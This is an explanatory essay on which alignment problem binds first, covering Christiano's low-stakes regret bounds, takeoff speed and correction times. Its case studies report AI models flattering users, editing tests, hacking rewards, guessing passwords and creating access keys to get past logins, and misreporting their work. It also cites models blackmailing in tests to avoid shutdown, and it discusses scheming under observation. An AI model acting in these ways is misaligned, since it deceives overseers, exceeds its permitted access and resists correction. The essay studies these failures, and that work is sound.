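# How takeoff speed and AI capability determine which alignment problem comes first

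## The two alignment problems, and why speed and capability matter

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, defined it more narrowly in a 2021 interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, saying that a system is aligned if it is *trying* to do what people want.

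Alignment work addresses two problems. The first concerns the *training signal*, which is the set of scores, labels or comparisons used in training to mark which outputs are good. If the signal rewards bad outputs, the model learns to produce them. The second is *catastrophe avoidance*, which means preventing rare actions whose harm is too large or too permanent to correct afterwards. Which problem would cause failure sooner depends on how fast AI improves and how capable it already is, so anyone dividing research money between the two has to judge both speed and capability.

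### How an error in the feedback becomes an error in behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it with feedback, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score to any answer. Under a standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the rater picks A 50% of the time, and if A scores half a point more, about 62% of the time. Finally, the developers train the original model to write answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its behavior before this step.

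Only the rater can check whether an answer is true in this procedure. Suppose raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. The reward model learns that preference, and training then optimizes for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training makes a model flatter more when flattering answers were already overrepresented among its high-reward answers.

A toy example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an assistant goes along with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training, and going along always earns half a point more reward than correcting the mistake, which corresponds to raters preferring it 62% to 38%. At its optimum, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(βd), where d is the difference in their rewards and β measures how hard the training pushes. The assistant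 then goes along with the mistake 41% of the time if β = 1 and 76% of the time if β = 4.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found flattery in several commercial assistants. They also found, in existing preference data, that people were more likely to choose answers matching a user's views. Checking raters against each other may not reveal this bias, because people who work under the same conditions can share it and so agree with one another. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025.

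That episode is the standard example of both a training-signal failure and a correction, because people noticed the problem and the company rolled the model back. A related failure is *reward hacking*, where a model scores well by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes.

### A fault that the average hides

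An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line. An agent might maintain computer systems for thousands of firms and, once in a million runs, wipe an archive and every backup of it. Any rater who saw that run would mark it down, so the training signal is correct on this point. Because such runs are so rare, the agent's average score is still excellent.

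Nobody is likely to see the run in time. Ten thousand test runs have about a 1% chance of containing one such case, and a 95% chance would require about three million runs. Retraining after the first archive is lost may protect the next one, but it won't restore the first.

The destructive run could be a plain mistake, or it could be the result of *scheming*, which means behaving well under observation to gain the power to pursue other goals later. If the model is scheming, even three million tests might not reveal it, because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

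### Why Christiano split the problem this way

In 2021 Christiano proposed working on alignment in a *low-stakes setting*, a situation in which no small number of AI decisions matters much, only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. He also gave a formula based on the harm one decision can do and the delay before retraining. The condition is more demanding than it sounds because it requires, for instance, that all the world's AI systems together cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

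When no single decision can do much harm, a good training signal is very nearly enough. Developers can train the model on the decisions that come up, without having to anticipate the tricky ones. When circumstances change, the model does badly until it adapts to new data, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm in total. Christiano admitted that this argument is heuristic for neural networks, because the proofs cover only simpler mathematical cases, but he thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it.

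He started with the low-stakes problem largely for methodological reasons. It cannot be harder than the full problem, so anyone who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the full problem too. He could also define it precisely enough to tell whether a proposed solution works, whereas he did not quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes. He also expected some results to carry over. For example, a method for finding out what a model knows would help people write a better training signal and catch a model that knows it is about to do harm.

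One might object that this rules out the danger by assumption, since the frightening scenarios tend to be abrupt. Christiano replied by imagining a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI is doing, those small steps can still add up to disaster.

The older way to divide the field is into *outer alignment*, finding an objective that captures what people want, and *inner alignment*, making sure that the trained model pursues that objective, including in situations it never met in training. This classifies faults by where they come from, whereas Christiano's division classifies them by whether people can correct them before they do serious damage. Faults from the same source can therefore fall on different sides of his division. A model that has learned the wrong goal has an inner alignment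 fault, but if its errors are small and visible, retraining on a good signal will fix it. The archive-wiping agent may have a bad objective, a bad goal or just a blind spot, but the archive's owner suffers the same loss in each case. Christiano found "outer" and "inner" useful as intuitive labels but too blurry as research problems. In particular, he feared that a researcher who took good generalisation for granted would overlook how models generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions they cannot, which he considered a core difficulty.

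His own division isn't clean either, and the best example of this comes from his interview with Filan. In it, an AI system is like an employee who cares only about performance reviews. The employee fakes a week's numbers, the manager finds out a week later, and from then on the review covers the whole month. That fix works, as does lengthening the review again, and every failure anyone has observed goes away. But the systems might someday deceive people in a way that people can never discover, or discover only after losing control of the reviews. A long run of successful corrections to the training signal is therefore weak evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen.

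### Takeoff, its speed and its continuity

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and *takeoff speed* is how long that period lasts. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), or fast (minutes to days).

*Continuity*, unlike speed, means that ability doesn't jump much from one system to the next. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes it as a measure of surprise. A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to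 all of them in about three years, without any jumps.

Much of the literature confuses speed with continuity by writing "slow takeoff" for a smooth one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that a smooth takeoff may well take *less* calendar time, because AI starts speeding up AI research earlier. It is safer to use "slow" and "fast" only for calendar time. The distinction also matters for correcting AI systems, because speed limits how many rounds of retraining are possible, while continuity affects how much developers learn from each round about the next system. A safety measure's success on last year's model is better evidence that it will work on this year's if the new model is only somewhat stronger.

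The best-known dispute about takeoff speed ran from 2018 to 2021, between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (It currently doubles about every 25 years.) He expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of any invention is easier to build, and a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until the world ended, more or less at once. He argued that regulation would keep weaker systems out of the economy, and that small technical steps can cross a threshold, as when a nuclear pile goes critical. His favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in brains produced an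 enormous change in abilities. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies constantly select AI for usefulness and would find such gains early. Even Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

World output is an awkward measure of how many corrections a takeoff allows, because AI could become dangerous inside a laboratory while the statistics stay flat. A more convenient measure, from Christiano's interview with Filan, is the time from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. Christiano's best guess was one to five years, and he thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of a single month. Both are very fast by ordinary standards, but if a correction took three months, a three-year takeoff would leave time for twelve corrections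 and a one-month takeoff for none.

### The simple thesis

Many people who think about AI risk hold some version of the view that only slow progress leaves time to correct the training signal, and that superhuman ability makes the signal itself the main difficulty.

The part about time has wide support. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Developers now patch them from one version to the next, but in a fast takeoff they might have to fix them all before release. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* called a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) better than a sudden one. One reason, given in the copy of that statement in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, is that a slower takeoff gives more time to solve the safety problem empirically. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues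 for deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a related case for an early start, on the grounds that a handful of leading laboratories can coordinate a slow takeoff more easily than a larger number could later.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) says that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that a confident solution for superintelligent AI is only a year or two away, even with AI speeding up the research. In the thesis, "slow" means slow compared with the *correction time*, which runs from a fault's first appearance to the release of a model trained not to have it, and includes the time people need to notice the fault.

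The part about superhuman ability depends on *hard-to-check tasks*, where neither a program nor a quick expert review can tell good work from work that looks good. Extra time may help little on these tasks, since raters keep rewarding the wrong answers. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to solve this problem with methods, usually AI-assisted, that let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge alone. Some experiments report the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's full ability that the model closes under weak supervision. For example, if the supervisor scores 60, the model could score 80 at full ability, and it scores 75 under weak supervision, the PGR is 75%.

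One weakness of the thesis is that greater capability aggravates both problems. It makes an AI's work harder to judge and increases the damage that one bad action can do. Speed and capability are also not independent, because a fast takeoff reaches superhuman systems sooner. Someone can therefore accept the whole thesis and still be unsure what to work on.

### What "binds first" means, and what one has to estimate

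A problem *binds first* if, at a given capability level, it would cause failure before the other one does. The problem that binds first is not necessarily deeper or harder in the long run. For a chatbot that can only talk, the training signal plausibly binds first. If the same model has the administrator's password, catastrophe avoidance may bind first, even though the model is no more intelligent.

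Testing the thesis on a particular system, or a particular forecast, takes six estimates:

1. The harm that errors can do before retraining removes their cause. If it is small, the setting is low-stakes and the training signal is most of the problem.
2. The correction time.
3. The pace of progress, and hence the number of corrections that fit before systems become much more capable.
4. The capability level at which people, with whatever help they have, can no longer judge the work.
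5. The level of ability and access at which a single failure could be irreversible. If a system gets there while people can still judge its work, catastrophe avoidance probably binds first.
6. The chance that a fix developed on weaker systems holds on stronger ones. This matters most at the *first critical try*, the first time a safety method must work on a system that could cause irreversible harm if the method failed. It also matters at the *handoff*, the point at which people entrust most alignment research to AI systems.

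## Test whether errors stay small enough to train away

The first of the six estimates is how much harm errors can do before retraining removes their cause. Christiano expressed this in symbols in his April 2021 definition of a low-stakes setting, and he argued that in such a setting a good training signal is nearly all that developers need.

### The definition

An AI system receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and gives an output y[t] for each one. In customer service, x[t] might be a complaint and y[t] the reply. U[t](y) is the utility people can expect overall if they make the system output y at step t and the system is aligned at every later step.

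U therefore measures how much one decision matters if everything afterwards goes well. A rude reply barely lowers it, because an aligned system would apologise in the next message. Wiping an archive and all its backups lowers it a lot, because later good behaviour can't restore the files. The bound ρ limits the difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between any two outputs at any step, so it caps the harm a single decision can do.

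The latency, k, is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. Developers can train it on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k. If k is 1, the system learns from each decision before making the next. If k is 30 and the system makes one decision a day, its training is always about a month out of date.

The low-stakes goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T), or a constant multiple of ρk√T, of what an aligned model would achieve over T decisions. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss allowed per decision shrinks as the run gets longer, halving when the run is four times as long. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound is informative only when that damage is small compared with everything at stake.

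### The regret argument, step by step

*Regret* is the gap between what an aligned model would have achieved and what the actual model achieved. Christiano started from the easiest case, in which developers can compute U exactly and k is 1. Let y[t] be the model's output, and y*[t] the output of an aligned model of comparable ability.

1. If the aligned model made every decision, the result would be U[1](y\*[1]), since U already assumes aligned behaviour from the second step on. The utility actually obtained is U[T](y[T]).
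2. In expectation, U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) equals U[t](y[t]). Both describe the same history, in which the actual model decides up to step t and an aligned one takes over.
3. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the regret U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) equals the sum over all steps of U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]).
4. Each term in that sum is the amount by which the model's output scored worse than the aligned one at a single step, on the same objective that developers train it on.
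5. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a model a little after each batch of data, keeps such a sum within O(ρ√T) if the loss is convex and the aligned model stays fixed. Christiano thought longer latencies worked in basically the same way, with the extra factor k.

For example, suppose a fully aligned run of three decisions is worth 1. The model's first output lowers that value by 0.02, its second is as good as the aligned one, and its third lowers the value by another 0.01. The run is then worth 0.97, and the shortfall of 0.03 is the sum of the losses at each step.

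These steps don't depend on why the model errs or which inputs it receives. But the objective must be right, because a model trained on a wrong one would converge just as reliably on the wrong behaviour.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), an older paper on programs that learn by copying an expert, uses the same cancelling proof. If a learner errs at a rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here u is the extra loss from one mistake if the expert then takes over, so it corresponds to ρ. A learner trained only on the situations the expert gets into can exceed the expert's loss by up to T²ε, because one mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. For 1,000 steps, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and u = 1, the two limits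 are 0.1 and 100.

Their method repeatedly collects the situations the learner reaches and retrains it on the expert's choices in those situations. It beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. This is decent evidence for retraining on live data, although mistakes in these games are harmless. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, but in the worst case u grows in proportion to T and the method loses its advantage.

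### An example with numbers

Suppose everything at stake is worth 1 and the hidden constant is also 1. The real constant is unknown, so the figures only illustrate the scaling. The system makes one decision a day for ten years, so T = 3,650, and new data takes a month to use, so k = 30. Then k√T is about 1,812. If one decision can destroy at most 0.00001 of the total value, the bound is about 0.018, and the system ends up within 2% of an aligned one. If one decision can destroy 0.001, the bound is about 1.8, which guarantees nothing because it is more than everything at stake.

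Christiano's formula overstates how much delay increases regret. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, credits Weinberger and Ordentlich with the best possible rate for a fixed delay, which here comes to ρ√(kT). Their method rotates decisions among k learners. If k is 30, each learner makes every thirtieth decision and has its feedback by its next turn. Each learner's regret is about ρ√(T/30), so the total for all 30 is about ρ√(30T).

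| | ρ = 0.00001 | ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's bound, ρk√T | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| Sharper bound, ρ√(kT) | 0.0033 | 0.33 |
| Every decision as bad as possible, ρT | 0.037 | 3.65 |

At the higher ρ, the sharper bound does guarantee something, but few people would accept losing a third of everything. The last row also shows that the original formula guarantees little over a short run, since it improves on the worst case only when T is larger than k², which is 900 decisions here.

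The sharper version, ρ√(kT), also doesn't depend on how finely decisions are divided. Splitting each daily decision into 1,000 smaller ones, each able to do a thousandth of the harm, changes nothing in the world. It leaves ρ√(kT) the same but makes ρk√T about 32 times larger.

Most of the remaining loss comes from delayed feedback. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits regret into a part that would exist even with instant feedback and a part caused by delay. In the example, with ρ = 0.001, these are roughly 0.06 and 0.32. The paper also shows that a few exceptionally late pieces of feedback needn't make the bound much worse, because the learner can skip them. In a low-stakes setting, each skipped decision adds at most ρ to the loss.

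### What faster progress does to the bound

Faster progress raises ρ, because more capable systems with more access can do more harm in one decision. If ρ starts at 0.00001 and doubles every year, it passes 0.001 in under seven years, before the ten-year run ends. A judgment that the stakes are low is therefore valid only for a limited time. It also has to hold for the system that will be running when the fix arrives, which may be more dangerous than the system that had the fault when people found it. With yearly doubling, ρ grows by only 6% during a 30-day latency, but if it doubled every ten days, it would grow eightfold.

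Retraining can itself contribute to this. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use Christiano's ρ and k in a sketch of how a developer might argue that a system is safe. They warn that training during deployment may improve the system's abilities and so give it access to more harmful actions.

Faster progress also changes the inputs. People bring new tasks to a more capable model, and by the time developers have retrained it on last month's requests, users may be asking for something else. How much harm this delay does depends heavily on how the inputs change. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) finds that delay only adds to regret when the data are drawn at random from a stable source (the stochastic case), but multiplies it when the data can change in any way (the adversarial case).

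Another limitation is that the standard guarantee compares the model with one fixed aligned model. If the right behaviour changes every 20 decisions and k is 30, the fixed model does badly too, so matching it is little comfort. Christiano noticed this mismatch but wasn't concerned. He said that similar methods give bounds against a comparison model that changes, and that he would also be happy to match the most competent aligned model at the end of training. That seems fair for slow change, but such bounds generally get weaker the more the comparison model changes, so his reply is least reassuring in a fast takeoff.

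### When one error cannot be undone

If ρ is close to the total value at stake, the argument fails no matter how much the system is retrained. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual goal, regret that grows more slowly than T, implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. It allows any number of harmful mistakes as long as average regret falls. A system with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decision might look excellent on average, but its chance of getting through 3,650 decisions without a catastrophe is about 2.6%.

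*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which without trying one. No learning method can guarantee a good outcome here without a further assumption.

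Both papers add a mentor the agent can ask for help, and assume that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. Under further standard conditions, the 2025 paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. This is real progress on avoiding catastrophes, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, so asking doesn't help if the mentor cannot tell which action is safe.

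### Convexity, and a utility nobody can compute

Even with a small ρ, the proof has two gaps. One is that it assumes the loss is convex, meaning that the loss halfway between any two settings of the model's parameters is never higher than the average of the losses at those two settings. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and SGD can work its way to the bottom. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, so the √T guarantee doesn't cover them.

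Christiano replied that if SGD fails to find the best model, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. The sensible comparison is with the best model that training can find, and he thought the bound was heuristic but valid for that comparison. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and the regret argument requires basically the same thing.

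The mathematics gives his argument limited support. *Online Learning* includes an exercise to show that, ignoring computation, regret can grow more slowly than the number of decisions, T, even for non-convex losses. The suggested rate is √(dT ln T), where d is the number of dimensions. For a network with 100 billion parameters, and a constant of 1, this falls below the worst-case regret of T only after about three trillion decisions. So learning with non-convex losses is possible in principle, but the case for real networks rests on experience with training them.

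A commenter raised a different objection to Christiano's reply, that the best learnable model might still be worse than whatever people would have used instead, such as human workers. If so, low regret against that model doesn't show that deploying the AI was a good idea. I think this objection is right, but it only concerns whether to use the system at all.

The other gap is that nobody can compute U, though it can sometimes be approximated. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) has a learner act up to a random moment, try one action, and then hand control to the expert, recording how well the rest of the task goes. This works when the task ends soon, but Christiano admitted that for many important decisions, the best choice depends on facts that people won't learn for years. He therefore lowered the target so that the model only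 has to do as well as the aligned one in *subjective expectation*, meaning by the best judgement available at the time, even if some actual runs turn out worse. He didn't think this changed the basic picture.

It shifts much of the difficulty onto the training signal, which now has to replace that judgement. Who takes over after each decision also matters. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who can drive a short, narrow road between cliffs that no policy the learner can acquire stays on. Scoring each action by how well the expert would continue steers the learner onto that road and eventually off the cliff, even though it could have managed a longer, safer route. Estimates of U or ρ should therefore assume that a system developers can actually train takes over after the decision.

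### Does the definition assume away tampering?

An AI system is part of the world it acts on, so it might alter its own reward or take over the training process. In the comments on Christiano's proposal, a reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* suggested that the low-stakes setting mostly assumes this problem away. The reviewer said the setting excludes direct tampering but still covers an AI that subtly changes its designers' preferences during training.

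Christiano answered that low stakes is a plausible claim about some real situations where the reward happens to be protected, and that it doesn't justify treating every reward as tamper-proof. If a developer's training method creates high stakes, the developer has to deal with them. He conceded that U depends partly on the training procedure, which leaves some room for cheating. The reviewer came to think that an assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI.

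Access to the training process counts towards ρ. A model that sorts invoices has a small ρ if it can affect only invoices, but a large one if it can also edit the records developers use to retrain it.

Buhl and colleagues show what it might take to meet the low-stakes condition. In their example, an agent does AI research in an offline data centre for 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They assume that every error the signal misses is as harmful as possible, and compare the number of errors the agent can make in one run with the number it would need to sabotage the research. If it takes 5,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes about five errors, which is tolerable if sabotage needs fifty. The argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, and it is still unclear what counts as one "action". They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman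 systems probably won't meet the condition, though earlier systems doing alignment research might.

### Is the low-stakes problem nearly solved?

A later reviewer of Christiano's proposal thought that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, and so that outer alignment, in Christiano's sense, was mostly solved. In support, the reviewer noted that risk scenarios now rely more than they used to on deceptive AI that changes the world abruptly and irreversibly. If this is right, most of the remaining work is avoiding catastrophes.

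Others are less sure. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, agrees that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but recalls that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning behaved worryingly, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacking test cases and OpenAI's o3 lying a lot. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* still puts outer alignment first among the reasons alignment might be hard. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* grants that parts of the work have proved easier than people feared, but includes the warning that this was alignment "on easy mode", with models that weren't really superhuman.

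That last point is the main weakness in the reviewer's case. Success on work that people can check shows that training removes errors they notice, but it gives little evidence about errors they would reward. Another commenter on the original proposal pointed out that a model in a low-stakes setting never has to generalize far to unfamiliar inputs, but the training signal has to do so instead.

### How small errors can still add up to disaster

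The bound assumes a perfect objective. Buhl and colleagues add a term for an imperfect one, which gives O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong when further training no longer helps. The new term grows linearly with T, so the average harm per decision never falls below a fixed level.

Suppose a system with the safer ρ of 0.00001 makes a million decisions and gets 10% of them wrong in ways the signal doesn't catch. With k = 30, the sharper bound puts the loss from learning at about 0.05. The uncaught errors could add a loss of 0.00001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1, which is everything, even though no single decision mattered much and retraining went as planned.

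Christiano described how this might look in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning helps more with goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, than with goals they can't, such as helping the voter work out what is true. In his scenario, police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has achieved something.

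For a while, people notice these problems and improve the measures. Then improving the measures becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that over to trial and error as well, with its own easily measured target. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really do get richer for some time, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

Slow progress doesn't rule this out. Christiano thought rapid progress would make it worse, but said he would be scared even with several years to respond.

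People can also lose the ability to retrain AI systems over time. In the AXRP interview, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". In his scenario, people eventually can't reverse the change, because almost all the world's work is by then done by AIs that don't want it reversed. Each act of delegation may have had a tiny ρ at the time, but once people can no longer retrain the systems, k has no upper limit and the setting is no longer low-stakes.

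## Measure how long a correction takes

The low-stakes bound takes the delay k as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it. The correction time is also longer than k alone suggests, because developers can't start retraining a model until somebody has noticed that something is wrong. It has five stages:

1. **Noticing.** Someone sees the bad behaviour and recognises it as a fault.
2. **Diagnosing.** Developers work out what in the training produced it.
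3. **Retraining.** They change the data or the reward and train again, often several times.
4. **Checking.** They test whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has broken.
5. **Releasing.** The new model replaces the old one.

When a check fails, developers return to an earlier stage. Companies rarely publish a date for every stage, but a few cases have enough dates to show which stages took the most time.

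### A flattering update, and the five days it lasted

The case with the best-documented dates is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

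A made-up example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer two points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

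OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Results were generally good in its automated tests of behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people too much. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

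The rest happened quickly:

- On Thursday 24 April the rollout began, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm.
- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On Friday 2 May it was still working on longer-term improvements.

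The rollout and rollback took about five days in total, and noticing the problem took three of those days. That is probably close to the best case. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and they could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the same amount of flattery had built up gradually over a year, fewer people might have complained.

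### Why a rollback is not a lasting fix

A rollback skips most of the work of a correction. Developers don't have to find the cause of the fault or train anything, since they already have a tested model to go back to. But a rollback only removes faults that the update introduced or made worse. Any tendency to flatter in the older GPT-4o remained, and another update with the same reward weights and tests could have brought the problem back.

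The lasting fix therefore took longer. When OpenAI announced the rollback, it was still testing changes to its training and planning to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. Eight days after the rollout began, users had the old model back, but the correction was still incomplete because OpenAI had not yet released a retrained model.

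OpenAI's release schedule gives a rough idea of how long that might take. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year or so after May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. A fix that waited for the next regular update could take a couple of months, even if the developers found it in a day.

### What Anthropic fixed in 2025

A rollback doesn't help if the older models have the same fault. That was roughly the situation in early 2025, when many models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was worried enough about the trend to write an internal memo. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he says the memo didn't age well.

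Leike's main evidence is an automated audit. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. It then tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released about four months earlier on 22 May. Opus 4.5 improved on it again eight weeks later, on 24 November.

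Some of the fixes were simple. To stop *agentic misalignment*, which includes the blackmail, Anthropic added some examples of good behaviour, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. Jon Kutasov, a colleague of Leike's, did most of the work. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero in Sonnet 4.5 and was still at that level when Leike wrote.

The four months between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 are a useful estimate of how long it takes to replace a faulty model once people know about the fault. Making the extra data was probably a small part of that time, since Anthropic had to train, test and release a new model. The full correction time was longer, because earlier models had already shown the behaviour. Release dates also don't show corrections made before a model is released. For instance, early versions of Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and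 Anthropic removed most of it.

Leike concluded that the newer models' ability to recognise an audit had some effect on their scores but explained little of the progress. His team found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to treat a situation as a test, and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If test awareness had produced the good scores, the model should have looked more misaligned. This is fairly good evidence about the Claude models of 2025, whose work people could still read and understand.

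The near-zero result also applies only to agentic misalignment. Leike didn't claim that Anthropic had eliminated the kind of test hacking Claude 3.7 Sonnet was known for.

### Reward hacking in the models of 2026

Anthropic reported reward hacking again a year later. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Part of the model's training rewarded it for completing tasks on simulated computers with a mouse and keyboard. A small fraction of these tasks opened on a login screen, but the instructions included no password, so training rewarded the model for guessing common ones, such as "admin123". In more extreme cases, the model created new access keys to get past the login screen.

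Anthropic's staff noticed this relatively early in the training run, while reading records by hand. They then built a test from tasks without the flaw to see whether the behavior had spread. All the production Claude models they tested looked for credentials in 100% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.1 tried something worse in about 20%. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it easy. On new tests for other tricks, such as searching for the file with the answers, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time.

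Anthropic removed the faulty environments only from future training runs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next model in this line on 9 November, about ten weeks after the system card. So even a fault that people spot during training can remain in the released model and go uncorrected until the next one. Noticing this fault probably took even longer, since other Claude models already had the habit before Anthropic measured it.

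The delay arose because Anthropic had tested the environments for loopholes before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks. It had also improved its testing without rechecking the older environments. An old check can therefore become unreliable as models improve, even if the environment it tested hasn't changed. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these loopholes when given much more computing time and special prompts.

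The record is better in coding, where Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes across a large group of environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models going back to Opus 4.6. In the environments the models shared, clear-cut false reports by a model about its own work fell from 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Every model still tried to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, though Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic seems to have gotten better at controlling reward hacking in coding, while the problem seems to have grown in computer use, where a model has many more ways to cheat.

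Some tricks also recur, such as *reward hacking* in timed programming tasks. The web page *Reward Hacking* describes how an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made a program look faster by moving its work into a function that ran outside the timed part. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes Fable 5.2 doing an unusual amount of work outside the measured function in another speed task. Mythos Preview came out before June, so a very similar trick was still around at least five months later. One task is weak evidence, and peralice calls the whole investigation tentative, but it is a reason to keep testing for faults after they seem to have gone.

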